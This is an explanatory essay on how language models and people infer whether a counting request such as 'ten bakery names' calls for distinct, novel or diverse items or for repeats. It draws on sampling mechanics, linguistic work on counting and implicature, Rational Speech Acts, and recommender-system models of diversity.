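# How AI systems infer that "many X" means many different X

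## What a counting request leaves unsaid

A counting request is a request for a specific number of items, or simply for a large quantity of them, such as ten names, fifty test cases, or every bug in a program. People make these requests of each other and now also of language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. People who ask for ten names rarely add that the names must differ, but most of them mean it. A system that misses this can return an answer that looks complete but is useless.

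The request "give me ten names for a bakery" doesn't specify that the names must differ from one another or be new to the asker. An answer could repeat Golden Crust ten times. It could list ten spellings of two names, among them Golden Crust, Goldencrust, The Golden Krust, Flour & Salt and Flour and Salt. It could offer ten quite different names that the asker turned down earlier in the same conversation, or ten different names that the asker has not come across. All four answers have ten lines with a bakery name on each, but only the last is any help.

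Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travelers, describing products), left half of each task's requirements out of each prompt, and checked whether three models from 2024 and early 2025 met the missing ones anyway. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met the missing requirement in at least 98 percent of outputs. They did so in 70.7 percent of cases for format requirements, which apply nearly everywhere, but in only 22.9 percent for conditional ones, such as a weather warning that only some trips need. If that pattern carries over to counting requests, models should find it easier to supply "the names must differ", which applies to almost any list of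 names, than "leave out the ones I rejected", which depends on one person's history. When the model version changed, compliance fell by more than 20 percent almost twice as often for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

Developers expect their models to fill such gaps. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior, directs a model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, without asking trivial clarifying questions. By that standard, a baker who asks for ten names wants ten different names. Linguists call what a speaker conveys without saying it implicature, a term older than the *Model Spec*. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

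### Distinct, novel and diverse

Items in one answer are *distinct* when none repeats another under the identity criterion in use, which is the rule for when two items count as the same. The ten spellings are ten distinct items when compared letter by letter, but only two when compared as names a customer might say aloud. The right criterion depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to register every web address that a customer might mistype needs all ten spellings. For the person naming the shop, the useful criterion is functional equivalence, under which two answers are the same if someone who has seen one gains nothing from the other. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test, based on whether a user would perceive two responses as meaningfully different.

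The rejected names are distinct, but the list is still worthless because none of them is *novel*, meaning new relative to either what the asker already has or what is publicly known. A name may be new to a baker in Leeds even though a dozen bakeries elsewhere use it, which hardly matters for brainstorming but matters a lot for a trademark application. Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or articles, makes the same distinction. *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Knowledge Transfer with Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2023) distinguishes a paper that is new to science from a recommendation that its reader did not expect. By that standard, a paper from 1975 can be a novel recommendation, while this year's breakthrough may not be if the reader already expected to see it.

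Some papers, including *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019), also use "novelty" for difference from the items already in the list. The word then covers newness to the list, to the asker and to the world. It is safer to use "distinct" for newness within the list, since a newly invented name written ten times is new to everyone, but the ten entries are not distinct. Checking for each kind of newness also requires different information. A system can check for distinctness using only the list. To avoid names the asker has rejected, it needs a record of the rejections, which may be incomplete. OpenAI notes that a ChatGPT conversation can exceed what the model can process, in which case the software cuts part of it. To avoid names that other bakeries use, the system needs a search or a very good memory of its training text.

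A list is *diverse* when its items spread widely over the possible answers. Ten bakery names like Golden Crust, Golden Loaf and Golden Crumb are distinct, and may all be new to the asker, but they aren't diverse because they all start with "Golden". *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) gives the example of a horror fan who gets *Scream* 1, 2 and 3, which are three different films but offer little choice. Some askers don't want diversity, such as a baker who has already settled on "Golden". More novelty isn't always welcome either. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a study of film recommendations in which too many unfamiliar titles could lower users' satisfaction.

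Diversity also depends on which users' lists one counts together. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* gives the case of a system that recommends the same five distinct items to every user. Each person's list is varied, but the whole population sees only five items. Similarly, if a thousand bakers each received the same ten excellent names, they would have only ten names among them.

### Requests that call for repeats

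Like the bakery request, a request for twenty rolls of a die, fifty copies of a label, or a realistic sample of 200 answers to a customer survey gives a number and a kind of thing. But for these three, a list without repeats is wrong. A die has six faces, so at least fourteen of the twenty rolls must repeat an earlier value, and on average about three will match the roll just before. The labels should be identical. In the survey, the repeats show how common each answer is. If 70 of the 200 customers would write "too expensive", a list that includes the complaint only once leaves out how widespread it is.

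A realistic sample needs repeats in the right proportions, which is harder than producing no repeats or only repeats. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had six models each write 1,000 image descriptions of a person in a coat, with stated targets for gender, ethnicity, height and coat color. GPT-4o made 75 percent of the people male when the target was 49.5 percent, and none Hispanic when the target was 20 percent. Llama 3.3 gave 96 percent of its people green coats, although the instructions called for seven colors in equal shares.

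A system can give repeats when the asker wanted different items (*unwanted repetition*), or drop or avoid repeats when the asker wanted them (*unwanted removal*). Jain and colleagues describe similar risks across separate answers, where a model may tell the same story arc every time a user asks for a story, or may misrepresent historical events in an attempt to be varied.

Ten Golden Crusts in one list are easy to spot. Models also remove repeats that should stay, which is harder to notice because the list shows no trace of the missing items. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a random digit, each time with all its earlier digits in the prompt. The overall shares were reasonably even, but the model tended to avoid the digits it had just given. When they asked for 1,024 digits in a single answer, some of the output repeated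 the same sequence every ten digits, so it was fairly even but far from random.

A measure of variety can contain the same mistake. Jain and colleagues sort tasks by the kind of variation users would want, and for rolling an imaginary die they define it as "different pseudo-random options". Applied to two rolls, this definition counts a pair of sixes as undesirable sameness, even though two rolls of a fair die match one time in six.

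### How a language model produces the items

Language models work in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers call this draw sampling, and Gu and colleagues point out that it happens outside the model.

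Temperature is a number, *T*, that controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. A token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose that only three words could open a bakery name, Golden, Flour and Corner, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Golden rises to 87 percent at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 51 percent at *T* = 2. Near zero, the software picks Golden almost every time. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order, so Golden remains the most likely word at every setting. Temperature also acts on tokens rather than whole names, so a higher setting may produce a new idea or only a variant such as Golden Krust. In their random-number tests, Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2, and at none of them did the output pass a statistical test against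 the distribution they had asked for. At higher temperatures, the models also failed more often to follow the answer format. Users can't always change the temperature. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, fixes it for its Kimi K2.6 model, even for programmers who call the model from their own code.

The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces what engineers call a base model. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and reason. Some of it consists of example conversations for the model to imitate. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly writes answers to a prompt, a reward scores each answer, and the training procedure shifts the model's probabilities toward the answers that scored well. The reward may be an estimate of how much people would like the answer, or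 an automatic check that the answer is correct. Either way, it usually scores one answer at a time. If raters like Golden Crust a little better than the alternatives, the reward favors making that name more probable everywhere, and does nothing to keep a second name probable. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model concentrates in this way on a few answers though many would be equally good. Gu and colleagues saw a form of it in digit probabilities, which were far more lopsided in post-trained models than in their base versions.

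Asking once for ten names can also give different results from asking ten times for one. In a single list, the names so far are part of the text from which the model computes its next scores, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate calls share only the prompt, so each starts from the same probabilities, without access to the names from the other calls. If one name has a probability of 0.4, ten calls will return it four times on average, even if every call works correctly. Even a model that spread its probability evenly over a hundred names would produce at least one repeat in 37 percent of such sets of ten.

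Real models' answers are far less evenly spread than that. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) gave 100 prompts, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", to four models from 2024 and 2025, repeating each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.9. Each model therefore produced about 1,000 entries per prompt, but the median number of different entries was only between 16 and 31, depending on the model and the exact phrasing. A hundred identical lists would have given ten. Some prompts had a limited number of possible answers, such as Shakespeare's plays, but there are more than 31 of those.

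Zhao and colleagues asked eleven models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 probability distributions, either in one answer or in 1,000 separate calls. With separate calls, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. With one answer, the best model passed on 40 percent of the distributions and the median model on 7 percent, so access to the earlier items helps modestly. That access probably also explains the cycling digits, because a model that can avoid its earlier items may do so where chance would have repeated them. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (2025), a Meta paper, describes a way for separate answers to exchange information while they are being generated. The design adds 2.8 to 5.1 percent more parameters, and the paper reports gains in accuracy but not in variety.

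### The order of work

Anyone who wants the right list, or who builds systems that should provide it, does best to start by asking whether repeats would serve the asker or defeat the purpose of the request, and what the items should be new to. The next step is to choose an identity criterion, a rule for when two items count as the same, because "repeat" has no meaning without one. Repeats can be measured only after that, since the same answer can contain ten different names by spelling but only two by sound.

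A bad score should be diagnosed before anyone tries to fix it. The repeats may come from separate calls, from post-training, or from a shortage of answers, as when someone asks for ten Great Lakes and there are only five. It makes sense to try better prompts and selection from a larger pool of candidates before training, because neither requires changing the model, while training costs more and few users can do it. The tests at the end have to include dice and surveys as well as bakeries, because a system that never repeats anything would get a perfect distinctness score on the bakery test and fail the other two.

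## What the wording of a request settles

An answer meets the literal wording of "give me ten bakery names" when the statement "the answer gives ten bakery names" is true. In the usual treatment of such statements, the number counts the members of a set, and a set contains each member only once, however often it is written down. If the members are names, an answer that lists Golden Crust ten times gives only one name, so it fails on the literal meaning alone, without any appeal to implicature. "Many names" works the same way with a vaguer threshold.

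Adding "different" changes the meaning of some sentences, even if it seems redundant in "ten different names", because the number can count more than one sort of thing. The philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1962 that people can't count things of a kind unless they know whether the one in front of them is one they have already counted. Anil Gupta later separated two kinds of knowledge about a noun. A criterion of application determines what qualifies as a river, for example, and a criterion of identity determines when two sightings are of the same river, even though all the water has changed in between. Speakers can fully agree about what a ship is and still count ships in two ways.

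### Ships and passages

In 1990 the linguist Manfred Krifka published an analysis of the sentence "Four thousand ships passed through the lock last year". It can mean that 4,000 different ships each passed through at least once. It can also mean that ships made 4,000 passages in total, which would be true if 2,000 ships passed through twice each.

Suppose that three ships used a lock last week. The Anna passed through once a day from Monday to Friday, the Bertha on Monday and Tuesday, and the Clara on Monday only, for a total of eight passages. The sentence "Eight ships passed through the lock last week" is true if "eight" refers to passages, but false if it refers to different ships.

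Krifka treats "eight ships" as a measurement, a little like "eight liters". The phrase applies to any collection of ships that numbers eight. On the ship reading, the sentence is true if such a collection passed through the lock. Only three ships did, so the sentence is false.

To get the passage reading, Krifka measures the week's traffic, which is an event, in units of ships. Gotham (2021) sets out the calculation in *Event-related readings and degrees of difference*. One divides the traffic into parts so that no ship passes through twice in the same part, counts the ships in each part, and adds up the counts. If μ(*e*) is the number of ships that pass through in part *e*, the sentence is true when μ(*e*₁) + … + μ(*e*ₙ) = 8. Dividing the week by days gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. Treating each passage as a separate part also gives 8. Treating the whole week as one part would give 3, but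 that division is not allowed because the Anna passes through five times.

Krifka attributes the choice between the readings to an unpronounced word before "eight ships" that has a different meaning in each reading. In 1997 Jenny Doetjes and Martin Honcoop developed the idea further, describing the passage reading as a count of pairs, each made up of a ship and a passage, such as the Anna and its Tuesday passage. The example has eight such pairs, and although five involve the same ship, each pair is counted only once.

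### What "different" adds

Barker (1999), in *Individuation and Quantification*, observed that "Four thousand different ships passed through the lock last year" has only the ship reading. With the three ships above, "eight different ships passed through" is false. This is a problem for Krifka's account, in which "eight ships" already applies only to collections of eight distinct ships. Adding "different" doesn't change which collections the phrase applies to, so the unpronounced word that produces the passage reading should work equally well with both phrases.

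Barker also objects that the account has trouble with pronouns. Someone could follow the original sentence with "They each tooted their horn when they cleared the last gate". In the small example that means eight toots, but "they" can refer to only three ships. Krifka had suggested that such a pronoun might refer to the concept of a ship. Barker replies that "each" and the tooting require actual ships, but accepts that an extended version of Krifka's account might solve the problem.

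Barker's alternative is to count temporal stages of ships. A stage is a ship during a particular event, such as the Anna during her Monday passage. The noun "ship" determines what qualifies (it must float, be big and so on), but context helps determine when two stages count as the same ship. If the stages count separately in context, eight of them passed through the lock, and "they" can refer to all eight. Adding "different" means counting by lasting identity, so the Anna's five stages count as one ship and the Bertha's two as another. The remaining stage belongs to a third ship, which makes the total three.

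Krifka had warned that counting stages could give too high a number. The Anna on Monday and the Anna on Tuesday are two stages, but together they make a longer stage, which somebody might count as a third. If every combination counted, the Anna's five passages would yield 31 stages, the Bertha's two would yield 3 and the Clara's one would yield 1, for a total of 35. Barker answers that ordinary counting has the same problem and the same solution, which is to count only units that don't overlap. Nobody counts twins as three children by including the pair as a third.

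The number of ships also matters. If four sightseeing boats each pass through a lock 1,000 times, it is odd to say that 4,000 sightseeing boats passed through. Barker proposes that the passage reading comes most easily when a person could plausibly lose track of which ship is which. Krifka's unpronounced word doesn't explain why four boats should differ from 2,000. The same problem arises with the Anna, the Bertha and the Clara. The calculation gives eight, but few people would say that eight ships passed through that week.

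Gotham accepts the idea of stages but finds Barker's version incomplete because it lacks a worked-out rule for combining "different" with the other words to produce the right meaning. "Most" raises a further difficulty. Barker explains why passages through the lock are the relevant events by relying on a property of numbers, which is that "eight ships passed through" is true in the same circumstances as "eight ships that passed through passed through". "Most" lacks this property, since "most ships that passed through at night passed through at night" is trivially true, whereas "most ships passed through at night" may be false. Yet "most" also allows a reading that counts passages. If all five of the Anna's passages took place at night and the other three by day, most passages were at night, but only one ship in three passed through at night.

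In Gotham's own account, the number in a sentence is a count of the longest stages that satisfy both the noun and any condition that context supplies. Without a condition, the longest ship stages are whole ships. If the condition is taking part in a passage through the lock, each passage yields one stage. "Different" selects the longest ship stages before the condition applies, so the condition can no longer divide a ship into one stage per passage. The account also covers "most", but Gotham acknowledges that it doesn't yet cover substances, as in "Two thousand gallons of blood pass through your heart every day", where the same blood passes through repeatedly.

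Even the word "different" doesn't always mean that each person is counted only once. Gotham (2016), in *Individuation and quantification in semantic theory*, imagines taking two flights and getting two hot meals on each. An airline reporting how many passengers it served a hot meal could count this as one passenger, two (one per flight) or four (one per meal). In Gotham's judgment, "different passengers" rules out only the count of four. Gotham also cites an example from Barker (2010), in which an airline employee has a stack of drinks receipts from two flights and needs the average spending on alcohol per passenger. The boss asks how many different passengers the receipts correspond to. Two receipts from one traveler on the same flight count as one passenger, but a traveler who bought drinks on both flights can count as two.

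### Works, copies and outfits

People often ask language models to list texts, and a text can exist in several copies. Gotham compares two situations. In one, Peter picks up three copies of *War and Peace*. In the other, he picks up a single volume containing three shorter works by Tolstoy: *Family Happiness*, *The Kreutzer Sonata* and *The Cossacks*. Assuming there are no other books around, Gotham judges three statements as follows.

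| Statement | Three copies of one novel | One volume with three works |
|---|---|---|
| Peter picked up three books | True | False |
| There are three books written by Tolstoy | False | True |
| Peter picked up three books written by Tolstoy | False | False |

The number refers to volumes with "picked up", because people pick up physical objects, and to works with "written by Tolstoy", because Tolstoy wrote texts. Gotham treats each book as a combination of a volume and a work, which gives three combinations in both situations. The statement that uses both expressions requires three combinations that differ from each other in both volume and work, and neither situation has them. By the same reasoning, a shop can fill an order for three books with three copies of *War and Peace*, but a model asked to name three books by Tolstoy has to name three works. Other verbs are ambiguous. "John read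 every book in the library" could mean every copy, or at least one copy of every work.

Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether the double requirement is part of what the words mean. *What copredication can(not) teach us* (Liebesman and Magidor, 2026) discusses the sentence "Granger memorized three yellow books", which several theorists hold to be true only of three volumes containing three different novels. Liebesman and Magidor had argued earlier that such sentences don't always require this. *Individuation criteria and copredication* (Sutton, 2024) gives a case that supports them. Two librarians are choosing insightful books for a display and have put the candidates in a pile. One examines the pile and says, "Three insightful books are damaged." This can be true even if all three are copies of the same book, because "insightful" only identifies the pile. Three copies would also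 be enough if the librarian claimed to have torn out the first page of three damaged, insightful books, but not if the librarian claimed to have memorized the first page of three such books.

According to Sutton, Gotham replies that the strict meaning always requires both kinds of difference and that speakers sometimes talk loosely. The arguments rest largely on the authors' own judgments about sentences, and those judgments vary. Both views have much the same practical result for a request. The words around "book" narrow down what the number counts, but the situation can override them.

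A number can also count things that never exist together. In a later paper, *Counting Configurations*, Krifka considers the outfits that someone can make from two shirts and two pairs of trousers. There are four combinations, but only two can exist at any one time because each garment can be in only one outfit. Krifka treats an outfit as a function from times and possible situations to garments, defined only where somebody has put those garments together. "Four outfits" then counts four functions, whether or not anybody ever wears the outfits. So two items can share a part and still be different, as two outfits are when they include the same shirt but different trousers.

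The same paper gives the example of a tangram set, a puzzle of seven flat pieces that can be arranged into figures such as an ice-skater. According to Krifka, one can say without contradiction that John has made many figures with his set but nearly always makes the ice-skater. "Many figures" here counts each time he assembles one, whereas "many different figures" counts kinds of figure, of which John may have made only two or three.

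A general theory of grammar also cannot supply the missing criterion for whether two things count as the same. Krifka discusses workers who announce a strike and, when it is declared illegal, try to get around the ruling by announcing another with similar goals and methods. Whether that is one strike or two depends on what "strike" means, which Krifka says "cannot be determined by abstract principles".

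### Which repeats the wording excludes

Suppose a system answers "give me ten bakery names" by writing "Golden Crust" on ten lines. Nearly everyone would take "name" to refer to a kind of thing, and on that reading the answer fails. If "name" refers to each written copy, as it might on an order for name tags, the ten lines contain ten names. The example of John's ice-skaters shows that English allows this sort of counting, and "ten different names" rules it out. Adding "different" therefore changes the literal meaning, but only slightly, because few people would have counted copies anyway.

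Neither wording settles whether Golden Crust and Goldencrust are one name or two. "Different" requires the names to differ but doesn't specify what counts as a difference, whereas the keyword DISTINCT in a database query comes with a fixed rule for comparing entries.

In a request for twenty rolls of a die, fifty copies of a label or 200 survey answers, the number naturally counts every roll, copy or answer, including repeats. Two rolls that both land on six are still two rolls. Adding "different" can make such a request wrong, because "fifty different labels" means fifty designs rather than fifty copies of one.

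The phrase "ten bakery names" doesn't exclude names the baker has already rejected. After a list of rejected names, "give me ten different names" can mean ten that differ from one another, ten that differ from the rejected ones, or both. "Ten names that aren't on the earlier list" avoids this ambiguity. No reading of "different" requires the names to be diverse, so all ten could still start with "Golden".

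## Inferring whether repeats are wanted

When the wording leaves open whether repeats are wanted, the hearer has to work out why the baker wants ten names. In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher H. P. Grice explained how people reason from a speaker's words to what the speaker meant. Most linguists who study the subject still accept the outline of his explanation but have replaced many of its details.

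### Grice's argument applied to a number

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats conversation as a joint activity in which each person expects the other to contribute what the shared purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and listed more specific maxims under four headings: quantity, giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more; quality, saying only what one believes and has evidence for; relation, which has the single maxim "Be relevant"; and manner, being clear, brief and orderly.

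A hearer who thinks the speaker is cooperating will assume whatever must be true for the remark to comply with these maxims. In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car says, "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver infers that it is open, or at least may be.

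Grice wrote the maxims for exchanges of information, but notes that the scheme should also cover attempts to direct what other people do, such as requests. A baker who was content with copies could have asked for one name and copied it nine times. The baker asked for ten, and nothing suggests a joke or a trick, so the request makes sense only if each name is supposed to add something that the others don't. The baker can expect the hearer to see this and has done nothing to prevent it, and has therefore conveyed that the names should differ.

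That conclusion excludes more than the literal wording does. Someone naming a bakery gains nothing from seeing Goldencrust after Golden Crust, or from seeing a name they rejected yesterday. This doesn't mean the list has to be diverse, because Golden Loaf still adds a little to a list that includes Golden Crust.

Grice also gives an example in which the asker needs copies. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six, and the screws are presumably all of the same kind. An identical screw still adds something because it fills another hole. The inference that each item must add something therefore applies to both names and screws, but whether a copy adds anything depends on what the asker will do with it.

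The same wording can lead to opposite conclusions, and Grice describes a similar pattern with the word "a". When told that someone went into a house yesterday, hearers assume it was another person's house. When told that someone broke a finger yesterday, they assume it was the person's own. When told that someone sat in a car all morning, they assume neither. Grice doubts that anyone would want to explain this by giving "a" three meanings, and prefers one meaning plus reasoning about what the speaker left out. By the same logic, "ten" doesn't need one meaning for names and another for labels.

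Allott (2018), in *Conversational Implicature*, a survey of the field, objects that Grice's maxims may indicate that a speaker is implying something without indicating what. In the bakery argument, the hearer can infer from the maxims only that each name must add something. The hearer has to know about shop signs to conclude that a change of spelling adds nothing. Grice does say that hearers also rely on background knowledge, and on the assumption that both people have it and know that they do. This assumption can fail when the hearer is a language model with no record of the names the baker rejected last week.

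The inference is also less reliable between people whose aims conflict. Allott repeats an example from the linguist Stephen Levinson in which a prosecutor asks whether something happened on many occasions and the defendant answers, "Not many." In ordinary conversation that answer would imply that it happened on some occasions, but the prosecutor can't rely on that and has to ask, "Some?" A company that pays an outside supplier for fifty designs has a similar reason to specify in the contract that the designs must differ, and how.

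### What cancellation can show

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without self-contradiction. The passer-by could say that there is a garage round the corner and add that it is closed, and a baker can say, "Give me ten names, repeats are fine." Grice called this explicit cancellation. By contrast, "Give me ten names, but don't give me ten" contradicts itself. In contextual cancellation, the situation removes the implicature without any added words. Someone who asks for ten names to check whether ten badges fit on a sheet of paper may not care if every badge has "Anna" on it.

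The inference passes both forms of the test, so the requirement that items add something isn't a fixed part of what "ten names" means. But passing doesn't prove the requirement is an implicature. *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* (Walczak, 2016) says that Grice never regarded the test as decisive. Someone who says Tom and Jane are married usually means married to each other, and can add "but not to each other" without contradiction. Walczak, like many linguists, counts "to each other" as part of what the speaker asserts, even though the hearer has to infer it. Allott makes a similar point about ambiguous words. A hearer told that Mary decided to buy a bat may picture the sporting kind, and the speaker can correct this without taking back anything the words themselves mean.

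The test may also miss some implicatures. In an example from Allott, one person claims that no part of *The Marriage of Figaro* is in a minor key, and another replies that the first aria of the fourth act is in F minor. The reply conveys that some of the opera is in a minor key, and the speaker can't cancel this because it follows logically from the reply. If this is an implicature, which some theorists dispute, then not every implicature is cancellable. In 2006 the philosopher Matthew Weiner argued on other grounds that speakers can't explicitly cancel some implicatures, and concluded that the test doesn't help to identify implicatures. Blome-Tillmann responds to that argument in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*.

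Linguists also test an inference by putting the sentence inside a longer one, such as an "if" sentence. If the inferred material changes the conditions under which the "if" sentence applies, that is a reason to count it as part of what the speaker says. Suppose the baker promises, "If you give me ten names, I'll pay you $50." Most people would probably agree that ten copies of Golden Crust don't earn the money. Ten names the baker turned down last week are a harder case, and a judge might well order the baker to pay. These judgments suggest that the ban on copies is part of what the baker says, while the ban on rejected names isn't. Allott cautions that some theorists think implicatures can affect "if" sentences too, and that in experiments from 1999 people's intuitions didn't clearly separate what a speaker implies from what a speaker asserts.

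An implicature also has to be something the speaker openly intends to convey. Hearers can infer much else from a remark, such as where the speaker grew up. In Allott's example, an employee speaks in a croaky voice so that the boss will infer that the employee is ill. The illness isn't an implicature, because the employee doesn't want the boss to notice this intention.

On this evidence, the baker's wishes need more than one label. The ban on ten copies of Golden Crust is best treated as part of the request's meaning in context, because it comes from taking "name" to mean the name itself rather than a written copy of it, much as a hearer chooses between two senses of "bat". The bans on Goldencrust and on the rejected names are implicatures, because the baker relies on the hearer to work them out. Leaving out a name that a bakery in the next street already uses may fit neither label. If the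 baker has never thought about other bakeries, the baker conveyed nothing about them, but a helpful answer would still omit the name because of what the baker is trying to achieve.

When a user says "repeats are fine", a system should treat repeats as allowed, but its goal should stay the same. Ten copies of Golden Crust would no longer break an instruction, but ten different names would almost certainly still be more useful to the baker.

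### Putting numbers on the inference

Grice's argument gives a direction but no strength. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, which researchers now know as the Rational Speech Acts model. The hearer starts with a probability for each thing the speaker might mean (the prior) and multiplies it by the probability that a speaker who meant it would choose these words (the likelihood). Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities:

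P(meaning | words) = P(words | meaning) × P(meaning) / sum of the same product over all meanings

The likelihood comes from assuming that speakers choose informative words. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) illustrates this with three faces, one of which belongs to the speaker's friend. One face has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". An imaginary literal hearer, who knows only what the words mean, would split the probability equally between two faces after "glasses" but would be certain after "hat". The speaker chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(α*U*), where *U* is the logarithm of the probability that this hearer would give to the friend's face, and α sets how strongly the speaker favors the more informative option.

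With α = 1, a speaker whose friend has both items says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third, while a speaker whose friend has only glasses always says "glasses". If the two faces were equally likely beforehand, a hearer who hears "glasses" and reasons about the speaker's choice gives the face with only glasses a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for a literal hearer.

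In the 2012 paper, researchers tested the calculation with simple objects such as blue circles. One group of 206 participants bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and their average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. Another group of 263 was given a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. To measure the prior, the researchers told other participants that a speaker had used an unknown word and asked which object the speaker meant. Those answers alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19. When the researchers combined them with the likelihoods, the correlation rose to 0.99, or 0.87 without predictions of 0 and 100. People thus appear to consider both which object a speaker is likely to mean before hearing the word and which word a sensible speaker would use.

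The same calculation works for a counting request. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Request | What the asker may want | Prior | Likelihood of these words | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten names" | Different items | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 92% |
| "Ten names" | Copies would be acceptable | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 8% |
| "Ten labels", in a print shop | Copies | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.540 | 95% |
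| "Ten labels", in a print shop | Different items | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 5% |

The likelihood of 0.05 reflects Grice's argument, since a person content with copies would nearly always ask for one name. Goodman and Frank describe a version of the model in which speakers are less likely to choose longer or harder utterances. That version fits this case because asking for ten names would give such a person more to read and no benefit. The likelihood of 0.6 is well below 1 because people who want different names could also say "some names" or "ten different names".

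The phrase "ten names" is twelve times as likely from someone who wants different items as from someone who wants copies, so the wording alone is enough to favor different items. Even with a prior of 0.9 for copies, the probability of different items would be 57 percent. With labels, the wording favors copies by only two to one, and most of the confidence comes from knowing what print shops usually do. If the customer has just sent in ten pieces of artwork, the prior for copies might drop to 0.1, and the same request would then give copies a probability of 18 percent.

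The best answer depends on the effects of a wrong guess as well as on probability. Ten different names also satisfy an asker who would have accepted repeats, so a system can safely supply different names even when the probability that the asker wants them is well below 92 percent. With labels, a wrong guess either way wastes paper, so the system is justified in asking when it is unsure.

The main difficulty with the model is choosing the words that the speaker could have used instead. The example with the faces had only two options, but a baker has an unlimited number, and the likelihoods depend on which of them the hearer considers. *On the Same Wavelength?*, a 2025 study of language models in a guessing game, used the models to generate the alternatives. Real speakers also aren't as rational as the calculation assumes. Goodman and Frank note that people make errors, speak under time pressure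 and often add unnecessary detail. An inexperienced user may type "ten names" only because ten is a familiar number.

### Why a second copy is often worth nothing

Grice's argument depends on the assumption that a copy wouldn't help the baker. One reason, from research on recommender systems, is that people use only a few of the items they receive. A baker can paint only one name above the door, and a person can watch only one film in an evening. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) models this limit mathematically.

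In Peng and colleagues' model, items fall into types, such as film genres. The user wants exactly one type, but the system has only a probability for each. Only items of the wanted type have any value to the user. The system chooses *n* items, and the user uses the best *k* of them. The researchers compare the best list for a user who can use only a few items with the best list for a user who can use all *n*.

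Suppose a system can suggest two films to someone. The person wants a comedy with probability 0.6 and a drama with probability 0.4, and any film of the right genre will suit them.

| List | Expected number of suitable films | Probability that at least one suits |
|---|---|---|
| Two comedies | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| One comedy and one drama | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two dramas | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Someone who will watch only one film needs only one that suits. The mixed list always includes one, while two comedies fail four times in ten. Two comedies score 0.2 higher in the first column because it counts every suitable film, including a second comedy that this person wouldn't watch.

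The example treats all comedies as equally good. If each film of the right genre instead has a 50% chance of suiting the viewer, independently of the others, listing the same comedy twice succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Two different comedies succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and one film of each genre with probability 0.50. If the chance falls to 20%, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.216 and 0.20 respectively, so two different comedies beat the mixed list. In this example, two different films always beat a repeated one, but covering both genres helps only when each film has more than a one-in-three chance of suiting. A list can therefore need distinct items without needing diverse ones. Counting suitable entries doesn't measure the benefit of distinct items, because it gives a comedy listed twice the same score as two different comedies.

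For longer lists, the central idea is diminishing returns. Peng and colleagues observe that three romance films may be much better than two when the system doesn't know which one the user will like, but that twenty are barely better than nineteen. They use an example from Netflix researcher Harald Steck, in which a user watches romance 70 percent of the time and action 30 percent. If the value of every film counts, the best list is all romance. If only the best film counts, and film values follow an exponential distribution, the best long list is about 70 percent romance and 30 percent action. Other distributions give different shares. When a few items can be vastly better than the rest, the best list leans further toward the likelier type, because another item of that type might still be exceptional.

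The model can even allot more space to what fewer people want. More shoppers want milk than ice cream, but shops give ice cream more space. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that nearly any milk satisfies a shopper who wants milk, so a few kinds are enough, whereas people who want ice cream often have a specific flavor in mind. A type's share of a long list is proportional to 1/log(1/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability that one item of that type satisfies someone who wants it. If *q* were 0.9 for milk and 0.5 for ice cream, ice cream would get about 77 percent of the list, however popular milk was.

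These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of users. The main version assumes that each user wants only one type and that each item belongs to only one, but a romantic comedy belongs to two types, and some users want both. Many of the results hold only as lists become very long. The model also treats the values of different items as independent, so it doesn't cover exact copies. Peng and colleagues warn against concluding that uniform lists are desirable when people can use every item, because the model leaves out other reasons for variety.

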